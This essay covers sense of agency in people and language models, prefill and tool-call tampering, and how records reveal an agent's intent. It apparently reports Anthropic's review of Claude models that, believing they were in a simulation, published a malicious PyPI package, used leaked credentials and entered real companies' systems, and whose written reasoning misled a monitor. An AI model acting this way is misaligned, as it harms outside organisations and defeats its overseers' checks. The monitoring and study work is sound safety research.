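| Movement | Colour shown | Control predicted by the comparator model | Control predicted by the goal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |

Participants felt in control when the target turned green, whether or not they had hit it. In the first experiment, the ratings were more than $10^{116}$ times as probable under the goal theory as under the comparator model. The second experiment included larger misses, which should be easier to notice. As the misses grew, the estimated effect of truthful feedback rose from 0.6 to 6.9, while the effect of feedback that matched the goal stayed at 18 to 19. The comparator model may therefore describe a small part of what happens when an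 error is large.

Schreiner and colleagues can't rule out that people take credit for good outcomes, because green was both the intended result and the pleasant one. They also removed most other feedback, so someone who could see the cursor, or whose arm had moved in an obviously wrong direction, might have answered differently.

Other experiments also suggest that people overlook changes that help them. *Avatar error in your favor* (Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which a computer silently corrected typists' errors and inserted others. The typists usually took credit for the corrections and blamed themselves for the inserted errors. In the paper's own experiment, players of a virtual-reality game lifted a finger to hit a moving button, and the virtual hand sometimes lifted a different finger. Players knew about these swaps and had practised spotting them,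 but they reported only about 24%. They were significantly less likely to report a swap that fixed their mistake than one that caused a mistake.

Part of the sense of agency forms before the action has any effect. In experiments reviewed in *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014), participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a colour then appeared. Just before the visible arrow, the screen showed another arrow that participants did not consciously see. They felt more control over the colour when this hidden arrow had pointed the same way as their response, although their actual control was no greater. Because this feeling depends on how easily someone chose an action, it is poor evidence that the action was carried out unaltered.

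### A planted word and a planted intention

A language model gets no physical sensation from producing an output. It generates each piece of text from the conversation so far, including its own earlier turns, and whoever controls the conversation can insert words into those turns. Nothing marks this inserted text, called a prefill, as written by someone else. The model could still recognise a prefill by rereading it and working out what it would have said instead. Or it could compare the prefill with a plan it formed at the time. That plan could survive in the network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes for each piece of text and reuses when processing later text.

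*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use such plans. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind. Lindsey then forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically called it an accident.

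Lindsey then repeated the test with a planted intention, taking a pattern of activations from a context in which the model was about to talk about bread and adding it to the model's activations for the part of the sentence before the planted word. This made the model more likely to accept "bread" as intended.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two main controls. In the first, the pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect than the pattern for the planted word. In the second, adding the matching pattern after the planted word, while the model was processing the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on whether the word matches something it had represented beforehand, much as people's ratings in Schreiner and colleagues' experiments depended on whether the colour matched their goal.

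The model can be fooled in a similar way. It had not written "bread" in either version of the test, so the planted intention turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When it accepted a planted word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case it confidently gave a plausible reason, but in the "bread" case it called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

In another of Lindsey's tests, models had to say whether they noticed an injected "thought" and name it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that success in such tests need not involve introspection. It tested 14 open models and found that injection tended to weaken any firm answer. Injection moved models towards "yes" when they were asked whether the Earth is flat, and moved several of them towards "no" when they were asked whether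 it is round. A model that would normally deny noticing an injected thought could therefore start to answer "yes" just because it had become less certain. The injected pattern is also still active when the model names the thought, which makes the right word more likely.

Lindsey had checked that injection didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. However, counting answers can miss a change in the underlying scores, because the same change can affect the answer to one question much more than another. Suppose injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 points relative to "no". If "yes" started 10 points behind, its probability is still only about 0.1%, but if it started 1 point behind, its probability rises from 27% to 88%.

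*Introspection or entropy?* also injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades", into models and then asked whether they had detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models gave significantly different answers in the two cases.

This criticism is less convincing for the planted word. If injection only made the model less sure that "bread" was an accident, injecting the pattern for any other word should have worked equally well, and it didn't. The results also don't settle what happened in Claude, which wasn't one of the 14 models.

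### Signs of recognition in a model's predictions

Researchers can look for recognition without asking the model a question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the *entropy* of these probabilities measures how undecided it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

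Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five open models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it processed its own answers and the other models' answers. Every model was most certain when continuing its own answers, so one model writing more predictable answers than the others can't explain the result.

The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. It was also essentially absent in a version of Llama-3.1-70B that had been trained to predict general text but not yet trained as an assistant.

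A model can show this effect without any concept of authorship. The *surprise* of a word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a word with higher surprise than expected tends to make the model less certain about what comes next. When they changed the activations that represent surprise, the model's certainty changed too. A model's own text usually has lower surprise than other text, which could account for part of the effect. A good imitation of the model's text might produce the same certainty.

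They also tested whether a model remembers what it planned to write about. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it usually settled on one of a few foods before writing anything. They then forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is". The model was less certain how to continue than when the prompt had asked it to describe haggis.

In another experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the model afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer. For the five topics on which it reliably detected a prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. They then replaced the activations stored for the original prompt with those from a prompt about the prefilled topic, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

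The researchers could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened. They did this by swapping in the stored activations from a prompt about haggis when the model had freely chosen a food. This worked for all eight topics, though for some the timing of the swap mattered. A swap could change the report even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report.

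The part of the swap that affected the model's representation of surprise did not change its reports, while the rest of the swap reproduced the whole effect. The model's uncertainty after foreign text and its ability to report that text therefore rely on different mechanisms, so a model may have one without the other.

These swaps were tested only on Llama-3.1-70B, and they leave some doubt about what the model compares. The activations for "Describe haggis" represent both the question and any plan for answering it, so the model would give the same reports if it detected only that its answer didn't fit the question. Lindsey's planted-word test is less open to this objection because the wording of the request stayed the same.

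### Words replaced while the model writes

Models might notice a change but not mention it unless someone asks. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the" in its answer, the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model answered 100 questions with 101 different substitutes. Three of the tested models then judged all the replies by majority vote.

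The average surprise of the words after a swap rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54, compared with an untouched answer to the same question. But fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies said that a word had been replaced. The models with the largest rise were not the ones that commented most:

| Model | Rise in surprise | Replies that called a word out of place | Replies that said a word had been replaced |
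|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

The rise in surprise doesn't show that the models detected tampering, because a sentence with "scarf" in the wrong place is hard to continue no matter who wrote it. Most replies became incoherent, became repetitive or kept returning to the odd word, although 12–48% still gave the correct answer, depending on the model.

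The method also made it harder for models to explain what had happened, because the software kept replacing words in their comments. One model wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern" while trying to describe the problem. These replacements may have lowered the number of clear reports, but they can't explain why many replies never mentioned an odd word.

When models did comment, they often gave a false explanation. One claimed that it had added the strange word to be playful. Another apologised for writing "Rowboat" when it had meant to write "That's all!" A third attributed the word to a typo by the user. The models may have guessed from the text, since an odd word in ordinary writing is much more likely to be a slip or a joke than something another party inserted. Typists who blamed themselves for inserted errors made a similar mistake. These false explanations are a problem for anyone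 who relies on a model's own account of why it acted.

### Asking models which text is theirs

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test recognition more systematically. They collected 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

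Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these opposing prefills, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged unaltered text. In this test, a claim of tampering from the model was therefore strong evidence that the text had been altered, but a denial was only weak evidence that it had not been. If half the texts contained an opposing prefill, a denial would still leave a 39–48% chance that the text had been altered.

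The model often returned to its original preference without reporting the prefill, much as Nielsen's participants corrected the drifting hand without realising it wasn't theirs. In other trials it reported the prefill but still followed it. The two cases together made up 32–40% of trials.

Models' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Wang and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's detection of altered reasoning to 95% with the strongest prompting they measured, but warning models about prefills in advance also increased false alarms. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that when a forced opening changed the outcome of a reply, ten open models said they had intended the reply about a quarter of the time. It also found that asking the same model about tampering instead of intention could produce a different answer.

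Models rarely point out a replaced output unless a question suggests there may be one. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced individual turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. When asked to judge the turns, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

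Correct answers can also come from superficial clues. When a different model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to flag it. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Copying a model's style and formatting could make a prefill harder to detect, and in one test, showing the writer examples of the target model's responses reduced detection.

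On software tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. People also tend to take credit for good outcomes, but the models' reason may be different. If a model usually succeeds at a task, failure is some evidence that another model did the work. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

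The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, larger models responded more strongly to their own text, but Cetoli found no clear link between a model's size and whether it noticed a swapped word.

### Tool calls altered after they leave the model

In all these tests, the model can read the altered text as part of its own turn. An altered tool call isn't always visible in this way. For example, a harness might garble a model's correct command while passing it to the Windows shell. The conversation would still contain the original command, so the model would be right to say it wrote that command, even though something else ran. Even a model that recognized its own text perfectly would have to discover the change from the result.

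A malicious router can alter a call before the harness receives it. The harness then adds the altered call to the conversation it sends back to the model, so on the next turn the model reads a call it didn't write, much like a prefill. A changed reservation number might be easy to notice if the customer's message contains the right one. A plausible but malicious software package might be much harder to notice, because the earlier conversation could fit either package. The router could also restore the original call whenever it sends the conversation back to the model, leaving no altered text for the model to recognise.

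None of these studies measures how often models would notice such changes. Wang and colleagues used software-task transcripts with many tool calls, but they compared work by different models rather than altering one call in a model's own work. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test conversations that mix a model's text with large amounts of tool output, and they don't know whether their results would hold there.

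A direct test would alter single calls in otherwise genuine sessions. It should also include unaltered sessions that failed for ordinary reasons. Otherwise, a model that tends to disown failed work could appear good at detecting tampering.

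## Inferring what an agent intended from what happened

Someone watching an agent from outside usually sees only the outcome, which is weak evidence of intent if actions often change on the way to execution. Suppose a company runs 10,000 booking agents that send one command each. One percent of them intend to cancel a stranger's reservation and always succeed. The other 9,900 send harmless commands, but the action channel turns 2% of these into the same harmful cancellation. The company then sees 100 harmful cancellations that an agent intended and 198 that no agent intended:

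$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{harm}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 34\%.$$

Now suppose the company copies each command as it leaves the agent and stores the copy where the agent can't edit it. For the 198 altered actions, the copy contains a harmless command, which suggests that the harm arose in the channel. If one in a thousand well-meaning agents sends a harmful command by mistake, such as by typing the wrong reservation number, that adds about 10 cases to the 100 intended ones. About 91% of the harmful commands in the record would then be intended, but the record can't show which ones.

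A second harmful action by the same agent can also be strong evidence of intent. If the odds of intent start at 1 to 99, and a harmful outcome is certain when the agent intends harm but has a 2% chance otherwise, each harmful outcome multiplies the odds by 50. Two such outcomes raise the probability of intent to 96%. This assumes that faults occur independently. If a harness garbles the same kind of command every time, the second outcome adds almost no evidence.

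### How one slip spreads in a repeated game

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, when a player cooperates, that player loses 2 points and the other gains 8. Each player therefore earns 6 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

*Tit-for-tat* is a simple strategy for this game. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It works well until something alters a move. In the table, player A means to cooperate in round 2 but the move comes out as a defection:

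| Round | Two tit-for-tat players (A / B) | Two apologetic players (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate / cooperate | Cooperate / cooperate |
| 2 | Defect by accident / cooperate | Defect by accident / cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate / defect | Cooperate / defect |
| 4 | Defect / cooperate | Cooperate / cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate / defect | Cooperate / cooperate |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another slip happens, and each averages 3 points a round instead of 6. The next slip may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. If slips occur at a constant rate, the players cooperate on only half of their moves in the long run, however rare the slips are.

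A *generous* player sometimes cooperates after a defection. If both players do this a third of the time, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. But a partner who always defects also receives cooperation a third of the time. A player can instead retaliate only after two defections in a row, though a partner can then defect every other round without punishment.

The apologetic players in the table use a *contrite* strategy, in which a player whose move came out wrong accepts one retaliation without hitting back. This ends the dispute quickly and doesn't require either player to guess what the other intended. But player A has to know that its move changed. If A receives a false report that it cooperated, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A.

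Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested what people do when they can see each other's intentions. Participants played the game for money, and each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. In the games with errors, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Some players saw only their partner's actual move, while others also saw the intended one. The results for hidden intentions come from an earlier experiment that the three researchers published in 2012. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of a session:

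| Benefit of cooperation to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times the cost | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players what their partners had intended offset the harm that errors did to cooperation. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, these players responded to the intended move 82% of the time. Players who couldn't see intentions often looked back over two or three rounds, apparently to work out what their partner had meant to do, while those who could see them relied more on the last round alone.

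Some players still cared about outcomes. When cooperation brought little benefit, about 15% punished accidental defections. When it brought a large benefit, about 19% forgave partners who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

The record of intended moves in this experiment was certain to be accurate because it came from the computer that altered the moves. Investigators of real accidents seldom have a comparable record.

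### Pilot or valve: USAir flight 427

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, went out of control near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated for more than four years. It concluded in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) that the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right, had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

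The rudder of USAir Flight 427 swung fully to the left just after the aircraft flew through turbulence from a plane ahead. AVweb's *USAir 427* reports that, in the airline's view, all parties agreed on this movement. They disagreed about its cause. A pilot might have held down the left pedal, or might have pressed the right pedal and a faulty valve sent the rudder left.

The valve had two slides, one inside the other, which directed hydraulic fluid to move the rudder. Tests showed that if the outer slide jammed away from its central position, pressing a pedal could push the inner slide too far and move the rudder in the opposite direction to the one commanded. NTSB investigators found that such a jam might leave no obvious physical trace, so an undamaged valve in the wreckage didn't rule out a jam.

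The flight recorder stored only 11 kinds of data, according to the NTSB, and Boeing considered these inadequate to prove what had happened. Investigators therefore used computer simulations to work out which rudder movements could have produced the recorded flight path. They also studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the cockpit voice recording. For pilot input to explain the crash, a pilot would have had to hold full left rudder for more than 20 seconds, until impact, and the evidence of the crew's behaviour didn't support this.

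The investigators also had evidence from another 737 whose crew, unlike flight 427's, survived. In 1996, Eastwind flight 517 suddenly turned to the right during its descent. The captain said he "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, which felt stiffer than normal, and the first officer saw him do it. The crew regained control and landed.

The recorder data fitted two explanations. In the NTSB's simulation, the captain pressed the left pedal and the valve moved the rudder the opposite way. In Boeing's, a fault in an automatic rudder system cleared, the plane turned briefly left, and the captain responded by pressing the right pedal. Both simulations matched the recorded heading to within one degree. The recorder stored the heading only once a second, and the brief left turn in Boeing's simulation fitted between two readings.

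The simulations couldn't show which explanation was right. The NTSB rejected Boeing's mainly because it required the captain to have reacted within a fraction of a second to a change in heading of less than half a degree. He would also have had to forget making an unusually large rudder adjustment earlier in the flight, although he had test-flown the plane that morning specifically to check the rudder. Boeing's explanation also conflicted with the testimony of both pilots and a flight attendant, who remembered the first movement as a turn to the right.

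### What the crash changed in flight recorders

In February 1995, after flight 427 and an earlier 737 crash, the NTSB recommended that aircraft record more kinds of data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued new recorder rules in July 1997. The NTSB still considered the upgrades for existing aircraft inadequate because they left out the force that pilots apply to the controls. In 1999, it asked the FAA to require 737 recorders to store the forces on the pedals, control wheel and control column at least twice a second. It also asked for the commands from the *yaw damper*, the automatic system that makes small rudder corrections.

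The force on a rudder pedal is better evidence of a pilot's command than the pedal's position. In the NTSB's account of the Eastwind flight, the reversing rudder pushed the left pedal back against the captain's foot, so the pedal moved little even though he was pressing hard. A force sensor would have measured his effort more directly than the pedal's position, which also reflected the fault. The yaw damper's commands matter too, because it also moves the rudder. If a recorder leaves out one source of commands, those commands can be mistaken for another source's or for a fault.

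### Which records a software agent needs

Someone monitoring a software agent can keep much better evidence than the recorder on flight 427 did. The monitor needs four records: the decision, the command as sent, the command as received, and the effect. Comparing neighbouring records locates the failure:

| Records that differ | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and command as sent | Writing the command | The agent means "aarrav" but types "aarav" |
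| Command as sent and command as received | The action channel | A router changes a reservation number |
| Command as received and effect | Execution, or a consequence the agent overlooked | The server crashes, or insurance ends along with a car rental |

Leaving out a record makes two kinds of failure look the same. If an agent decides to cancel booking 12 and the tool receives a command to cancel booking 21, the agent may have mistyped the number or a malicious router may have changed it. A record of the command as the agent sent it would show which happened. In the example with 10,000 agents, a log kept only at the tool would contain 298 identical harmful commands, with no way to distinguish the 100 intended ones from the rest.

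Comparing only the decision and the effect shows that something went wrong but not where. It can also miss two changes that cancel out. For example, a router might swap a reservation number and a later program might swap it back. The customer would be unharmed, but the company would still want to know about the router.

The monitor should copy each command before any router handles it and again just before execution. If one program writes both copies, an attacker who controls that program can make them match. Signatures and chained logs can protect the copies from later editing. The two copies also need a shared identifier, since an agent may send several similar commands within a second.

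The record of the effect, like a postcondition, should be based on the state of the world rather than on the tool's reply, and it has to be broad enough to include unexpected consequences.

When the sent and received commands differ, the records aren't enough to tell whether the cause was a fault, tampering or an override. A separate log of authorised changes can help if it includes the rule or person behind each one. Any change missing from that log is then a fault, tampering or an override that someone failed to record.

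The decision is the hardest of the four to record because no instrument measures it directly. The best substitutes are the request the agent received, any plan it wrote before acting, and its written reasoning. The monitor should also keep everything the agent read before acting, because an agent can carry out the action it chose and still be wrong about what it was acting on.

### When the command is sound and the belief is false

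In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet.

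In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that a simulated user regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public package index. It spent much of the session trying to get a PyPI account, then published malicious code under that name. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

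The commands ran as the model sent them and did what it intended, so all four records would have matched. The error was in the model's stated belief that PyPI was part of the simulation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. Anthropic then considered them closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

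Anthropic tested Mythos 5's stated belief in several ways. In one test, separate copies of the model saw each result from the session in isolation and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. It could recognise the evidence but explained it away in context. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

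Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from that point, a method called *resampling*. If an agent acts because of a belief, changing the belief should change the action. When Anthropic added more signs of a real internet just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It continued with out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs either way. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was explicitly told that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

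These results suggest that the model was willing to continue unless it was certain the companies were real, not that it intended to harm real companies. It mostly stopped when told plainly that they were real. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different justification. While looking for a fictional company, it found a real one with almost the same name, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed the evidence for each part of this reasoning separately:

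| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's belief that it had permission therefore influenced its actions, while evidence that the company was real made little difference. But the model had almost never checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that nobody had.

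A third model, used for internal research, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop was weak evidence of good judgment. A single good outcome can be as misleading about an agent's tendencies as a single bad one.

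Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned despite the false beliefs. It identified two problems: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence.

The models were arguably entitled to believe their instructions. Many of their training tasks took place in simulations, which Anthropic thinks may have biased them towards concluding that they were in one. This makes the initial mistake understandable, but it is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5's later behaviour. The model never tested its belief systematically, and it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of such an exercise.

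The assessment is limited because Anthropic was examining its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify their outputs. The reruns also started from transcripts that already contained misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the incidents separately.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a later case that involved no setup mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

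Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Their training may have improved, or they may recognise that they are being tested.

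### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of a language model's decision, but it can mislead the people and programs that read it. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the incident transcripts with and without Mythos 5's reasoning. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions without the reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed.

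The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions looked like an ordinary exercise. A sensible approach is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, although this will produce more false alarms.

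Asking the model questions afterwards gives further evidence, but its answers depend on the phrasing. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

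Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into text. In 19% of the actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the tool produced descriptions of a real system. The tool can invent things, so Anthropic treated this as weak evidence. Anthropic put more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But resampling is better suited to testing whether a stated reason affected what the model did.

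### "My action was altered"

When an action causes harm, the agent has reason to say that its command was changed on the way to the tool, whether that happened or the agent intended the harm. How useful this claim is for inferring intent depends on how often each kind of agent makes it.

Of the 298 harmful cancellations, 100 were intended. If every agent claims that its action was altered, the claim adds no information, and the chance of intent stays at 34%. If all the innocent agents make the claim but only 40% of the guilty ones do, the chance that an agent making it is guilty falls to 17%. But innocent agents may not notice the alteration, since language models often fail to notice text that someone else has planted in their own turns. If only 35% of the innocent agents noticed and made the claim, while all the guilty ones made it, the claim would instead raise the chance of intent to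 59%.

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied such excuses in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The computer again reversed one move in eight. In some sessions, players had to send a message with each move saying which one they had chosen. Nobody could check the messages, and lying carried no penalty.

Most messages were honest, but most claims of an accident were false. When a player defected and said they had chosen to cooperate, this was true 24% of the time when cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the player, and 8% of the time when it gave 1.5 times as much. Given how often players intended to cooperate, about 10% of all defections were accidents in the first case and 4% in the second, so a defection with this excuse was still roughly twice as likely to be accidental as defections overall.

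Partners took the player's history into account. In the game with the higher benefit, they forgave a defection with an excuse 52% of the time if the player had cooperated in the previous round and said so, but only 16% of the time if the player had also defected with an excuse in that round. The messages increased cooperation in the first round from 47% to 60% in this game. In the game with the lower benefit, cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, though this drop may be due to chance.

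Forgiving an excuse without checking it can make lying profitable. In the game where a cooperating player loses 2 points and gives the partner 8, a player who defects on purpose and blames an accident earns 8. If the partner believes this and both cooperate in the next round, the player earns another 6, for a total of 14. Honest cooperation in both rounds would have earned 12. If the partner instead retaliates once while the player cooperates, as a contrite player would, the total is 8 − 2 = 6. One retaliation therefore makes a false excuse unprofitable, even if nobody discovers the lie. But retaliation also takes points from players who defected by accident.

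A company running software agents can often check an agent's excuse. If the agent claims that the tool received a different reservation number, the company can easily compare the command the agent sent with the one the tool received. "I thought it was a simulation" is much harder to test, because the company has to consider what the agent had read and how it would have acted with other information. A claim is more convincing if the agent makes it promptly, before anyone complains, and stops any work that depends on the altered action.

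Even a harmless command in a trusted record doesn't completely clear an agent. An agent that has learned how a harness garbles certain commands could send one that looks innocent, knowing what the harness will turn it into. The records would still show that the action channel really did alter the command. Investigators could check whether the agent had seen the same alteration before, and whether it had written the command in an unusual way that triggered it.

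Investigators could also check whether the alterations helped the agent. An ordinary fault helps or hinders an agent's goals by chance. If half of all alterations would help an agent, the chance that ten in a row do so is only 1 in 1,024. But among 10,000 innocent agents with ten alterations each, about ten would have such a run by luck, so the pattern justifies examining an agent's records more closely but doesn't prove intent.

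## Moral responsibility for an altered action

Even when records show exactly where a command changed, they don't settle who is responsible for the harm. It is easier to begin with a human agent, because philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be responsible for anything. Suppose a booking clerk asks to cancel reservation 12, the system cancels reservation 21, and a stranger arrives at the airport to find no car. A simple argument clears the clerk:

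1. People answer only for what they control.
2. The clerk did not control what happened after she sent the command.
3. So she does not answer for the cancellation of reservation 21.

The conclusion follows from the premises and is often right. But each premise depends on what "control" and "answer for" mean.

### What the clerk controlled

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act compelled when its source lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind or captors carry someone off. Book 5 gives a closer parallel, in which A takes hold of B's hand and strikes C with it. B has not struck C voluntarily. An intruder who invents a cancellation and sends it in the clerk's name uses her in much the same way.

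When the system turns 12 into 21, however, the clerk contributes something, because she sent the command that the system corrupted. Her case is more like Aristotle's examples of acts done through ignorance. One man fired a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked, and another thought a pointed spear had a protective button on its tip. Aristotle counts such acts as involuntary if the person later regrets them.

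But Aristotle doesn't excuse all ignorance. He says lawmakers punish people who are ignorant through carelessness because those people could have taken care. To explain why people are responsible for their bad characters, he gives the example of a man who can't call back a stone he has thrown but could have chosen not to throw it. The example also fits commands. The second premise is true of the time after the clerk pressed "send", but she may still be responsible for what she did before.

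*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had lost control of the car, but knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a clerk who sends the command without checking the result, despite knowing that the system sometimes swaps digits, can't put all the blame on the system.

This duty to guard against alterations needs limits, since any channel can fail. It should depend on how likely the alteration is, how much harm it would do and how easily the clerk could prevent it. A clerk who skipped a quick lookup after paying a $500 hotel deposit would have a poor excuse, but she could reasonably skip one after sending a reminder email.

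A clerk who didn't know about the swapped digits but should have is harder to judge. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) contrasts two views. Michael Zimmerman holds that she is to blame only if her ignorance came from an earlier act that she knew was wrong, such as deliberately ignoring a warning notice. George Sher allows blame even if she never realised she was doing wrong, provided her ignorance came from her own beliefs and habits.

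### Luck in what the channel does

The first premise has wide appeal. If someone steps on your toes and you learn that someone else pushed her, you stop blaming her. But people don't apply the principle consistently. Suppose two clerks skip the same lookup. One clerk's payment goes through, while the other's fails and costs a customer $300. Many people would blame the second clerk more, although neither controlled what the channel did.

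Nagel (1979) uses the term "moral luck" for cases in which people judge someone partly by things beyond that person's control. He describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and is killed, but will have only a little carelessness to regret if no child appears, though his negligence is the same in both cases. Nagel suggests that blame in such cases seems to depend on the product of the person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. By that formula, a clerk who did everything right gets no blame however large the loss, because her fault is zero.

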